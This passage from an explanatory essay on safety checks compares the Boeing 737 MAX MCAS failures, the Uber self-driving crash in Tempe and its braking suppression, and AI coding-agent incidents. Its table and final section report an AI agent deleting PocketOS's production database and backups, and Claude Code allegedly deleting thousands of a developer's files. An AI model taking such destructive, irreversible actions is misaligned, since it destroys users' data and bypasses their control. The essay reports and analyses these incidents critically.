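Pilots could disable MCAS with cut-out switches, as the crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight had done before landing safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. After the first crash, it ordered crews to use a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came four months later. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display,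 so a crew could have to take over without being able to see what had gone wrong.

Boeing's redesign compares the plane's two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. Boeing chose a threshold wide enough to allow for normal differences between the sensors, which limits wrongful rejections, but narrow enough to block false readings. With only two sensors, the software can't identify which one is wrong, but it can still abstain. The comparison would still miss an error if both sensors were wrong by about the same amount.

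If the new software detects a broken circuit in one sensor, it keeps MCAS running on the other instead of abstaining, with no second reading to compare. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Other changes limit the damage if a false reading gets through. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a cap on how far it can move the stabilizer in total leaves the pilots able to control the plane with the column.

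### The braking delay in Tempe

In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the software did have an output filter, and the filter held back the brakes. Uber was testing its driving software in a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US investigators' report, gives the sequence:

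| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changes several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second |
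| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

With each new classification, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it failed to work out that she was crossing the road.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms could trigger extreme manoeuvres. It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but the car didn't alert them when the delay began.

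Another rule limited braking after the delay. The software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. In Tempe, the collision was already unavoidable within those limits when the delay began, so removing only the delay would have started the alert and gradual slowdown a second earlier but would not have made the car brake hard.

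The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, if it had started braking then as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast. By the same estimate, that change would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. The NTSB also faults Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking, an independent check on Uber's software, during tests because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

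After the crash, Uber gradually removed the suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and changed the software to store an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Most of the improvement must have come from recognising the woman earlier, since the old software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

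Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression. But at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph on ordinary routes.

### When holding back causes harm

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection. For a car deciding whether to brake, holding back does no harm if the hazard is false but may kill someone if it is real. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, F the harm from braking hard for a false alarm, and H the extra harm from failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected cost of pH, so the car should brake when

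p > F/(F + H)

If failing to brake is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 1%. The agent in the earlier example had to be at least 98% sure before deleting a database. Requiring the same certainty before braking would make the car far more dangerous, even though it might look cautious.

False alarms still matter, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. A short wait can be worthwhile if new information is likely to change the decision and acting later will still be effective. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the one-second wait.

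A designer therefore has to work out what happens when a filter blocks an action. Blocking a deletion leaves the data where it is, but blocking emergency braking leaves the car moving towards the person in front of it. The car brakes to reach a minimal risk condition, so the filter is blocking the safe stop.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Which check was missing or failed | Was there a safe stop? |
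|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No effective output bouncer before the deletion | Yes, the agent could leave the staging task unfinished and ask |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Human output checks, one not followed and one that missed the errors | Yes, the firm could remove the citations or file later |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No input bouncer to compare the sensor readings | Yes, MCAS could switch off and leave the pilots flying |
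| Uber's test car | An output filter wrongly held back braking | Yes, but only by braking, which the filter prevented |

An extra check that could only block actions would have suited the first three cases. In Tempe, a stricter filter on braking would have made things worse. The car needed an independent system that could apply the brakes, such as the one Uber had disabled. Handing control to a person was not enough in Tempe or on the two 737 MAX flights, where the operator or crew had little time and incomplete warnings.

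### What incident reports leave out

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, classifies the deletion as an incident because it caused harm. If another agent had run into the same credential problem and asked its user what to do, nobody would have had a reason to report it. Such entries therefore can't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't, or how often they stop in time.

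A Lion Air crew switched off MCAS and landed safely, one of the few successful stops on record. Investigators examined that flight after the same plane crashed on its next one. The case also shows the danger of relying on a single success, because the FAA took it as evidence that an average crew could cope.

The quality of the evidence also varies. Investigators of the Tempe crash had data from fractions of a second before the impact, while the PocketOS story comes mainly from two companies that each had reason to blame the other. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a later case with even weaker support, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, using a cleanup script that protected some linked folders but not the folders nested inside them. This would be a good example of an incomplete check, but the account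 is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

These cases don't show how often an abstention check would have worked. A check chosen in hindsight can catch the one known error, but the reports don't show how many correct actions it would also have blocked. The check might also have failed. A prompt asking someone at PocketOS to approve the deletion would have helped only if that person had read it, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they were shown.

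A long list of accidents in systems that had no check to reject unclear inputs or wrong outputs wouldn't show that such checks prevent accidents. If 95% of companies let their agents delete data without approval, about 95% of the accidents would happen at those companies even if approval made no difference. Measuring the benefit would require comparing accident rates in similar systems with and without the check, using records of uneventful runs as well as accidents.
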